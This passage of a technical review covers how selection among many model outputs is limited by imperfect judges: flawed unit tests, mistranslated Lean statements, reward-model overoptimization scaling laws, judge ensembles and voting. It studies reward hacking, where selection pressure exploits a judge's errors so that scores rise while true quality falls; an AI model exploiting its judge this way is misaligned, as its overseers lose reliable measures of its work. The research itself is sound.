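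- The maintainers of MBPP+ had already removed 21 broken tasks, which left 378.
- On another 28, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a bug in the code that compared answers containing very large numbers.
- On 29 more MBPP+ tasks and 14 HumanEval+ tasks, some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so at least one of the two sets of tests was inconsistent with the other.

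Stroebl and colleagues dropped a total of 57 of the 378 remaining MBPP+ tasks. Not all 57 had tests that rejected every correct answer, but 15% is a high rate of problems for short, widely used programming exercises.

Ambiguous instructions also cause false rejections. One HumanEval task doesn't make clear what a program should do with an empty list. Some programs raised an error and failed because the tests expected an empty list in return. Whether those programs were wrong depends on what the task's writer wanted.

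### Proof checkers and the statement they check

A proof checker such as Lean has a false positive rate of zero for the statement it checks. The success formula then simplifies to

S_n = 1 − (1 − T × p)^n

A proof checker sets no ceiling below 100%, as long as the generator has some chance of writing a proof that the checker accepts. If p = 0.001 and T = 90%, 3,000 candidates succeed 93% of the time. With F = 5%, the ceiling at that p would be 1.8%. A weak generator can therefore match a much stronger one by trying often enough, which imperfect tests prevent. The checker's remaining errors are false rejections, such as when a proof takes too long to check, and more draws can make up for those.

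The guarantee covers the formal statement, but the user usually cares about a question in ordinary language, and the two can have different answers. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose someone asks whether two different natural numbers can have a difference of 0. In ordinary arithmetic they can't, but a careless translation into Lean makes the claim true, with 3 and 5 as the proof. The checker correctly accepts this proof, but the answer to the original question is wrong.

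The harm from a bad translation depends on who writes the statement and when. If a person sets the statement before the search begins, a mistake in it affects one problem, and every accepted proof of that problem answers the wrong question. Over many problems, the share with faulty statements limits how often the user gets a true answer to the intended question.

If the generator writes the statement as well as the proof, each draw may mistranslate the question into something easier. In an invented example, 95% of translations are faithful, and the generator proves 1% of those statements. The other 5% are wrong, often in ways that make the statement easy, and the generator proves 20% of them. A draw then gives a correct, accepted answer with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and an accepted proof of the wrong statement with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The ceiling on accuracy is about 49%,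 even though the checker never accepts an invalid proof.

This ceiling is lower when the original theorem is harder, as with unit tests. A person can remove it by checking one formal statement before the search, which is usually much less work than checking the proofs. Software rarely has an equivalent check, because unit tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include.

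## How reward models' limits scale with their size and training data

A reward model can improve with more parameters or more training comparisons, whereas someone has to write better unit tests by hand. Measuring how much this helps selection requires knowing the true quality of far more answers than people could rate. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to rate the answers instead.

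### The gold reward model

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project on training language models to follow instructions. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction. The gold model scored both, and the researchers always recorded the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They collected 100,000 comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

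Each smaller model then acted as the judge of n new answers, and the gold model scored its choice.

One of the instructions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a judge with 12 million parameters picked:

| n | Answer picked | Judge's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
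| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The judge's score never falls as n grows, while the gold score goes up and down. Scores from a single riddle are too noisy to show a trend, so Gao and colleagues averaged over many instructions. The gold model, the experiment's standard of quality, also makes mistakes. It scored "pothole" above the usual answer, "sponge".

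### The best-of-n curve

On average, the gold score rose with n and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to it:

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, in standard deviations, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection moves the generator's output. For best-of-n selection, d depends only on n and is 1.18 for 10 candidates, 1.90 for 100 and 2.43 for 1,000. The numbers α and β depend on the judge. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the rise slows and turns into a fall.

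The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance at which the peak occurs, as the maximum score. A perfect judge of normally distributed quality would have an α of about 1.3 and a β of 0 over this range. The table shows the gain for three invented judges with α = 1.

| β | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 | Turning point | Gain at the peak |
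|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.16 | n ≈ 43 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.16 | n ≈ 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.97 | 1.36 | 1.54 | 1.66 | n ≈ 180,000 | 1.67 |

Lowering β from 0.30 to 0.20 raises the peak gain by half and moves the turning point from 43 candidates to 1,400. The turning point moves so far because d grows only with the square root of ln n. For the same reason, the curve is flat near its peak. With β = 0.20, drawing 60,000 candidates instead of 1,400 reduces the gain by only about 7%.

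Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many shapes. However, using 60 times as many candidates raised d only from 2.43 to 3.16, so the experiment tested the formula only about 30% beyond the original range of d.

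The formula can't hold for every n. It predicts that quality falls without limit, but as n grows the judge's choice settles on the answer it scores highest, which has a fixed gold score. The researchers also found no good formula for the judges' own scores. These grew almost linearly with d, but not closely enough for a linear fit to predict them at larger n.

### What more parameters and more data change

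With the training data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the judge's number of parameters. β fell as the judges grew, so larger judges had a higher peak. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak gain for a judge of a given size.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and using them to select answers gained almost nothing. Test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the preferred answer, is 0.693 for a model that always gives even odds. With 2,000 comparisons, it was 0.686. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the old ones. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different ones gave 0.655.

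Above the threshold, all the reward models improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, though Gao and colleagues noted that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings. α and β changed less regularly with data than with model size.

The figure of 2,000 is probably specific to this setup. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) trained judges with about a billion parameters on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons. On average, their rankings correlated with the gold model's at 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36. Each average is uncertain by more than 0.2, so the judge trained on 1,000 comparisons may not have learned anything useful. With all three judges, quality rose and then fell as n grew.

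The size of the generator mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the judge's score and the gold score. This suggests that the location of the peak depends mainly on the judge, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both generators were far weaker than current models.

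They also suspected, on what they called weak evidence, that two reward models with the same test loss would withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and training data. If so, measuring test loss, which takes little compute, would show how far someone could safely raise n. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) later fitted a power law to test loss against the number of parameters, with an R² (the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains) of 0.989. A lower loss should mean a better judge, but this fit doesn't locate the turning point.

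Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and up to 12,500 candidates. In one version, they made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. Larger judges and more data again gave better results.

They then trained five copies of each judge on the same data, with different random starting points and data order. Giving each answer the lowest of its five scores removed the fall in quality, with or without wrong labels. Averaging the scores did not remove it when a quarter of the labels were wrong, because one copy that badly overrates an answer can still raise the average. For a judge of 44 million parameters, using five copies improved the final gold score by about 30% without wrong labels and about 75% with them. Using five copies also helped at every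 judge size they tried, so it can add to the gains from a larger judge.

### Noise and failure outside the training range

Gao and colleagues attributed the gap between α and the slope of the judge's own score to random noise, which makes the winner's score too high at any n. They attributed β mainly to the judge failing on answers unlike those it was trained on, such as unusually long ones.

If larger models handle unfamiliar answers better, this would explain why β falls as the judge grows. The fit alone doesn't prove the explanation, because other kinds of error can also produce a rise and fall.

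In reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to earn a high score from the judge, the curve has a slightly different form, R = d × (α − β × ln d). Gao and colleagues calculated that if researchers collected new comparisons and retrained the judge k times along the way, the final gold score would rise by β × d × ln k, assuming α and β stayed the same each time. Retraining reduces the loss from unfamiliar answers because the new comparisons cover the answers that the generator has started to write, but it does not reduce the loss from noise.

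Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this with small open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The judges became more reliable over four rounds, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization (a falling gold score while the judge's score rises) remained after the fourth. The results fit the explanation, but the experiments did not include best-of-n selection, which leaves the generator unchanged.

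### A limit set by the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing rule for data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that selection may use, the gain grows like

√(min(ln M, K))

so whichever is smaller, ln M or K, sets the limit.

The mathematical model has a large pool of possible answers, each with a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The training data are M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the answers' quality or which prompt will come up. The proof sets two separate limits on the gain, one that depends on K and one that depends on M.

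**The limit from K.** A standard inequality in information theory limits how much a change of distribution can raise the average of any quantity f:

average of f after selection ≤ K + ln(average of e^f before selection)

Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's quality exceeds the average, where t is any positive number. Quality is normal before selection, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

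gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, so we can choose t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the right side. This gives the earlier limit for normally distributed quality, a gain of at most σ√(2K) however good the judge is.

**The limit from M.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Since qualities are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the expected quality of the others is the average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. Even someone who knew their exact quality could do no better than pick the best of them, or pick an answer outside the comparisons if they were all below average.

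Let Z be the amount by which this best choice exceeds the average. Z is zero if every compared answer that is relevant is below average, or if there are none. The value of e^(tZ) is then at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × excess quality) over the relevant answers in the comparisons. The average of that total is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Because e^(t × average Z) can't exceed the average of e^(tZ), taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

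gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same step gives a gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply at once:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The argument doesn't depend on how anyone trains the reward model, or even on there being one.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a simple procedure comes close to this limit. It picks about √(2M) answers and ranks them by comparing every pair, so 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 answers. It then chooses the highest-ranked relevant answers as far as K allows. For large K and M, its gain approaches σ√(2 × min(K, ln(p√(2M)))). Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. When the comparisons are noisy, ranking answers by their share of wins gives the same result but takes more comparisons.

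In practice, K should grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller K applies less optimization than the data could support, while a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n selection, K is about ln n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to M, and ten times as many comparisons would justify ten times as many candidates. If the ranking procedure is a better guide than the upper limit, n should grow only with √M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about three times as many candidates.

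In theory, the gain levels off beyond this point but does not fall. The judge in the proof scores each answer at its expected quality given the data, and choosing from more answers by that score never lowers average quality. The fall in experiments must come from something the theory leaves out, presumably the errors that trained reward models make on unfamiliar answers.

### Ten training sets, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

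To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with 70 billion parameters, as the gold model. The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model was at least 17 times the size of any judge and came from a different family, whereas in the 2022 experiment the largest judge was half the size of the gold model and had the same architecture.

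The prompts came from Arena, a website where people compare chat models. A 4-billion-parameter generator wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired them to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained each judge on ten sets of comparisons of increasing size, from 600 (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000 prompts). Each judge then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gain at any n. They fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to these peak gains, with four choices of f.

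| Judge and labels | R² with √(ln M) | R² with ln M | R² with √M | R² with M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, the square root of ln M gave an R² of 0.989 for the middle judge and 0.972 for the largest. In the noisy version, random variation flipped about a third of the labels. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a calculation that imitates reinforcement learning.

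These fits are strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, and they rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is much weaker, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger judges with exact labels, but ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest judge with noisy labels.

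Under this rule, if 600 comparisons support a gain of 10 marks, then 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, support a gain of about 14. The natural logarithm of the number of comparisons rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and the ratio of the square roots is 1.40. Increasing the gain by another 40% would require doubling the logarithm again, which takes about 90 billion comparisons.

This example ignores the constants, which can matter a lot. The fitted curve includes a constant a, and the increase is 40% only if a is zero. In the theory, p has a similar effect, because ln(pM) = ln M + ln p, and ln p is negative. The largest n in the experiment, 8,192, gives a K of 8.0, so if p were 1, K would become the tighter limit at about 3,000 comparisons and more data would stop helping. But the gain kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons, so p was probably about 1% or less, if the theory describes the experiment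 at all. At p = 1%, the upper limit from data rises by roughly 80% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, twice as much as in the example.

The good fit is also a little surprising because the experiment differs from the theory. In the theory, a comparison is informative only about the two answers in it. The judges in the experiment chose among new answers to new prompts, so they could succeed only by generalizing from one answer to another. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this generalization. Each larger training set also added new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. Someone who collects one comparison per prompt could see a different curve. Finally, the fits test how the peak gain grows with M, not whether the best n grows in proportion to M.

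True quality didn't follow a bell curve either. For all four prompts checked, the gold scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. Very good answers were therefore probably rarer than the theory assumes, which would make extra candidates less useful.

### When people or other judges define quality

A gold model makes these experiments affordable, but it leaves out some of the error that matters in practice. Gao and colleagues pointed out that people's labels can differ from what people really want, for instance when labelers pick an answer that only looks right. Their experiment can't measure this difference because it treats the gold score as correct. They also warned that reward models tend to be correlated. If the judge and the gold model both overrate confident answers, the experiment doesn't count this as an error.

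Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall when people judged the outputs. They trained summarization models against a reward model to varying degrees and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light training but got worse with heavier training, until the reward model's predictions were the opposite of what people preferred. The study used reinforcement learning, which pushed the models much further from their starting point than best-of-n usually does.

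"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports results for seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy at predicting people's choices by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At the first rate, increasing the data from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons would add only about 3 points.

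Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used far more data, 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with users' votes as the labels. Their reward models had 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Whether more data helped depended on who or what defined a good answer:

- On tests that planted errors or irrelevant answers, loss fell steadily with more data for all three models.
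- On tests with known right answers, such as code and mathematics, the 72-billion model improved on all of them. The smallest improved on none, and the 7-billion model got worse on some of the harder ones.
- On tests of people's or GPT-4's preferences, more data didn't help at any size, and loss sometimes rose.

The third result may come partly from a disagreement about length. Early in training, the reward models predicted the voters' choice 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer and 57% when they preferred the shorter one. The first figure stayed about the same during training, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. More data therefore gradually reduced the models' bias toward longer answers. But the Arena users and GPT-4, who supplied the test labels, partly favored length and formatting, so a less biased judge could score worse on those labels.

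Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when their models chose among 256 answers. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI grader is told to value concise answers, the chosen answers kept improving as training data grew to about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose grader tends to prefer longer answers, the 72-billion-parameter judge did best with 0.6 million pairs. The same judge can therefore seem to reach its limit with less or more training data, depending on how quality is measured.

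Newer studies have found similar patterns with judges other than standard reward models. *RePO* (2025) studied a training method that has no separate reward model. It fitted the results with the kind of curves that Gao and colleagues proposed, using GPT-4's preferences as true quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, true quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, true quality fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

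*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested best-of-16 selection of programs, with language models as judges and unit tests to check which programs worked. With strict instructions, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters overrated the programs it chose by 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no bias, and one with 8 billion parameters overrated its choices by 0.38. Changing one word in the instructions also switched some Llama and Mistral judges from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. Asking a judge to write its own solution before scoring reduced the bias for models that could solve the problems, but increased it for the smallest one, which couldn't.

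## How verifiers improve with more compute, and where shared mistakes stop them

A judge improves with more parameters and training data, but its user can also use more compute on each verdict. The judge can write out its reasoning before deciding, score a candidate several times or read the candidates side by side, and several different judges can vote. These methods help less when the verdicts share mistakes, because additional verdicts don't correct a mistake that all of them make.

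### Scoring at once or reasoning first

A scoring verifier reads a candidate once and outputs a number. The 2021 verifier for grade-school mathematics worked this way, as do most reward models. A generative verifier gives its verdict as text. In 2024, Lunjun Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to answer "Is this solution correct?" with "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Some later versions write a long check of the solution before giving the verdict.

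Verifiers need solutions marked right or wrong to learn from. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems already produces many of these, but the usual methods use them only to improve the generator. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), Sareen, Moss and colleagues also used them to teach the generator to judge whether a solution is correct, yes or no, so that one model did both jobs. With 512 candidates per problem on MATH-500, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way scored 4% higher than one that had learned only to solve problems and was then prompted to judge its own answers. On physics questions from GPQA, which were unlike the training problems, the advantage was more than 10%. Better judging wasn't the only cause, because the joint training also made single answers more accurate.

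Written reasoning makes a judge much slower. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares a scoring verifier of 1.5 billion parameters with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that reasons in writing. On one graphics processor, a 32-billion-parameter generator took 24 minutes to write 32 solutions to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The scoring verifier judged them in 1.7 seconds, while Heimdall took 57 minutes to check all 32 twice.

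The table shows the accuracy of the scoring verifier with 32 candidates per problem, alongside a majority vote on the final answer.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidate | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Answer with the largest total score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score minus a penalty for rare answers | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

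On both AIME exams, picking the highest-scoring candidate did worse than using no verifier. The verifier gives some rare wrong answers very high scores, and the last two methods protect against this by combining scores with votes. The penalty in the last row is 0.5 × ln(n)/(m + 1), where m of the n candidates reached the answer. In an invented example with 32 candidates, one answer appears once with a score of 0.95, and another appears twelve times with an average score of 0.80. Best-of-n picks the first. The penalty lowers the first answer's score to 0.08 and the second's to 0.67, so the last method picks the second.

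Montgomery and colleagues then gave the scoring and reasoning verifiers the same total time for writing and checking solutions, combining each with votes. On AIME 2025 the scoring verifier won at every budget below 22.5 minutes, by 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes and by 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. With more time, the reasoning verifier won. Their timings explain most of this pattern. The generator can write about 16 solutions in 13.8 minutes if scoring takes almost no time, but only one or two if Heimdall has to check each one twice.

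This result is more useful for showing the effect of a verifier's compute use than for ranking the two verifiers. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the paper's half-point margin accounts only for the random choice of candidates. A faster reasoning verifier would also move the crossover. The experiment does show that a better judge can give worse results if it leaves too little time to produce candidates.

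### Finer scores, repeated verdicts and separate criteria

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok and colleagues made a general-purpose language model a better judge without any training. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge attempts from Terminal-Bench V2 and measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge scores a successful attempt higher than a failed one.

| What they changed | Pairwise accuracy |
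|---|---|
| From the most probable score to an average over 20 possible scores | 73.1% → 77.5% |
| From one evaluation to the average of 16 | 74.7% → 77.5% |
| From one criterion to the average of three | 75.2–76.4% → 78.3% |

Averaging over the possible scores gives the judge no new information about an attempt, as Kwok and colleagues note, but it preserves small differences that rounding would hide. In one example, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. One attempt ran the original query for five minutes and compared the outputs, while the other never checked its result against the real database. The judge's written comments mentioned this difference only in mild terms, and the judge usually gave both attempts the top score.

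| Scoring method, 100 evaluations of this pair | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over the five scores | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average over 20 scores | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If coin flips broke its ties, the whole-number judge would pick the correct attempt 56 times in 100, so finer scoring clearly helped. But finer scoring also led to wrong picks in some cases that the whole-number judge had scored as ties.

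Most of the 4.4-point gain from finer scores probably came from breaking ties, which count as failures in this measure. Kwok and colleagues also reported that the average gap between the scores of correct and wrong attempts, divided by the gap's standard deviation, rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps were normally distributed, this increase would raise pairwise accuracy by less than one point.

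Repeated evaluations cancel errors that vary between evaluations but leave the judge's consistent mistakes, just as averaging human ratings leaves the errors that raters share. In the normal model used earlier for human raters, a rise from 74.7% to 77.5% with 16 evaluations means that about three quarters of the noise was the same every time, so unlimited repetition would reach only about 78%.

For the separate criteria, the judge rated whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form and whether the logs showed errors. Averaging the three ratings worked better than using any one alone, presumably because the judge doesn't always make the same mistakes on each criterion. The three improvements in the table overlap, since each experiment ended between 77.5% and 78.3%.

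Kwok and colleagues used all three methods to choose among whole attempts by agents. To avoid comparing every pair, they placed the attempts in a ring, compared neighbours, and then compared the leaders with all the others. With 20 attempts and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Average single attempt | Judge's choice | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
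| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 from each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The judge achieved 38% of the possible gain on the first benchmark and 25% on the second. On Terminal-Bench V2, the gain was only about three of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the strongest of the three models solved 76.8% alone, and the judge gained only 1.4 points over always using that model, or about seven of 500 tasks. On MedAgentBench, a test of medical record-keeping, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%.

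### When a majority of judges makes things worse

Suppose the user asks k pass-or-fail judges and goes with the majority. Let T₁ and F₁ be one judge's true and false positive rates, and T_k and F_k the majority's. The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of T to F, so Iyengar shows that k judges lower the ceiling exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

Voting hurts if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A majority vote amplifies the view most judges already hold, so if most of them accept a particular wrong answer, it passes almost every time.

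The table shows three invented cases with nine judges, in which half of the candidates are correct and each judge alone accepts 28% of wrong answers.

| Which wrong answers the judges accept | T, one → nine | F, one → nine | Ceiling, one → nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, each judge with a 28% chance | 95% → 100% | 28% → 8% | 77% → 93% |
| Only a plausible 40%, each judge with a 70% chance | 95% → 100% | 28% → 36% | 77% → 74% |
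| Only a plausible 35%, each judge with an 80% chance | 70% → 90% | 28% → 34% | 71% → 72% |

In the first row, the judges' mistakes are independent, and voting removes most of them. In the second, most judges accept the same wrong answers, so voting increases false acceptances by a factor of 1.29 and true acceptances by only 1.05, which lowers the ceiling. False acceptances also rise in the last row, but the ceiling doesn't fall, because a single judge there rejects too many correct answers and voting increases true acceptances by a slightly larger factor than false ones.

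Iyengar tested the condition on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that eight language models had judged. Each call went to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, a single call accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, so the acceptance rate rose by a factor of 1.026 for correct answers and 1.052 for wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

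The condition held on MATH-500, where nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems. But the average ceiling stayed at about 72%, and the share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the eight extra calls wasted money but did little harm.

On GPQA, nine calls accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones than a single call. The ceiling rose on 86% of questions, from an average of 57% to 64%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. The judges' average acceptance rates predicted a gain of 10 points with 64 candidates, about twice the actual gain. Averaging over all questions hid how the judges' accuracy varied with difficulty.

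### Combining different judges

Different judges should share fewer mistakes than repeated calls to one judge. In 2023, Coste and colleagues used the lowest score from an ensemble of five reward models to prevent overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues reported the same year that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

The simplest way to combine judges is to average their scores, which gives bad judges as much influence as good ones. Weaver (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) estimates a weight for each judge with the help of right-or-wrong labels for a small share of the questions. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma et al., 2026) estimates the weights without any labels.

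FUSE relies on how often the judges agree. Suppose that half of the candidates are correct and that three judges make independent mistakes, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The first and second agree on 74% of candidates, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Let c be the share of candidates on which two judges agree minus the share on which they disagree, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The accuracy a₁ of the first judge then follows from agreement alone:

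(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so a₁ is 90%. This works because, if mistakes are independent, two judges can agree more often than chance only by both being right more often than chance.

Shared mistakes make the calculation inaccurate. If the second and third judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, and so agree on 74% of candidates instead of 62%, the formula estimates the three accuracies as 78%, 92% and 78%. This ranks the second judge above the first, which is actually the most accurate. Lee and colleagues found that an older method built on this idea, which assumes independent mistakes, did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 experiments.

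Their method first turns each judge's scores into accept or reject, choosing the thresholds that make the judges' mistakes look as independent as possible. The pattern of agreement among pairs and trios of judges provides a test of this independence without labels. The method then estimates each judge's accuracy from the agreement among judges, and uses these estimates to calculate, for every trio, the probability that each candidate is correct. Finally, it averages these probabilities across trios, fits weights on the judges' original scores to match the averages, and returns the candidate with the highest weighted score.

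Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 100 candidates per question from two Llama models, with up to 33 judges. Weaver had the labels for 5% of the questions. The researchers used the answer key to identify the best single judge, which a user without labels couldn't do.

| Test and size of generator | Random pick | Best single judge | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
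| MATH-500, 8 billion | 49.9% | 82.8% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 83.9% | 99.2% |
| MATH-500, 70 billion | 78.0% | 87.2% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| GPQA, 8 billion | 28.3% | 41.9% | 37.8% | 47.1% | 40.5% | 95.2% |
| GPQA, 70 billion | 42.9% | 59.1% | 60.1% | 66.4% | 66.8% | 81.0% |

With the larger generator, both weighted methods of combining judges beat the best single judge by 6 to 8 points. With the smaller one, results were mixed, and the plain average did worse than the best single judge on both tests. The perfect judge's 95.2% on GPQA is mostly luck, because the questions are multiple-choice and a hundred guesses will nearly always include the right option.

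When the researchers mixed questions from five tests and took Weaver's labels only from GPQA, FUSE's lead with the smaller generator grew from 4.3 to 6.8 points. Weights learned from one kind of question may therefore not work well for another.

Ensembles gained much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Lee and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of 649 questions from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, leaving out questions with no correct answer among the 50. A random pick was right 52.1% of the time. The plain average of seven judges (51.4%) and Weaver (51.2%) did slightly worse than that. The best single judge got 53.5%, and FUSE did best with 54.3%, a gain of 2.2 points out of a possible 47.9.

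The table gives Weaver 66.4% on GPQA, but Iyengar got about 43% for the same generator, no better than a random pick. The two papers agree on MATH-500. The difference may come from how each paper obtained its scores, since Iyengar took a published score while Lee and colleagues ran Weaver as one of their baselines. Weaver's gains on GPQA are therefore uncertain.

### Judging the candidates together

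Most judges score each candidate separately. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built a small verifier that scores them together. It passes the generator's internal representations of every candidate's final answer through a single transformer layer, where each answer can draw on information from the others. It also uses the share of candidates that reached each answer to estimate the probability that each candidate is correct.

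A vote count also uses information from the whole group, but it can rank a correct answer too low when that answer appears only once. In one of the paper's examples, a simple verifier gave its highest score to the only correct solution among 16. Weighting the scores by votes pushed that solution down because no other solution had the same answer.

A generator with 1.5 billion parameters produced the candidate solutions to competition mathematics problems. With 64 candidates on AMC 12, an American school competition, the new verifier chose correctly 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the strongest ordinary judge on that test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. To test whether the extra information mattered, Kim and colleagues trained the same verifier on one candidate at a time, and it did no better than a much simpler one. The new verifier's advantage was consistent only from about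 16 candidates upward.

The verifier judges 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, while a method that asks a language model to read all 16 and choose takes about 130 seconds. But the verifier needs the generator's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. Kim and colleagues also tested it only on mathematics with small models.

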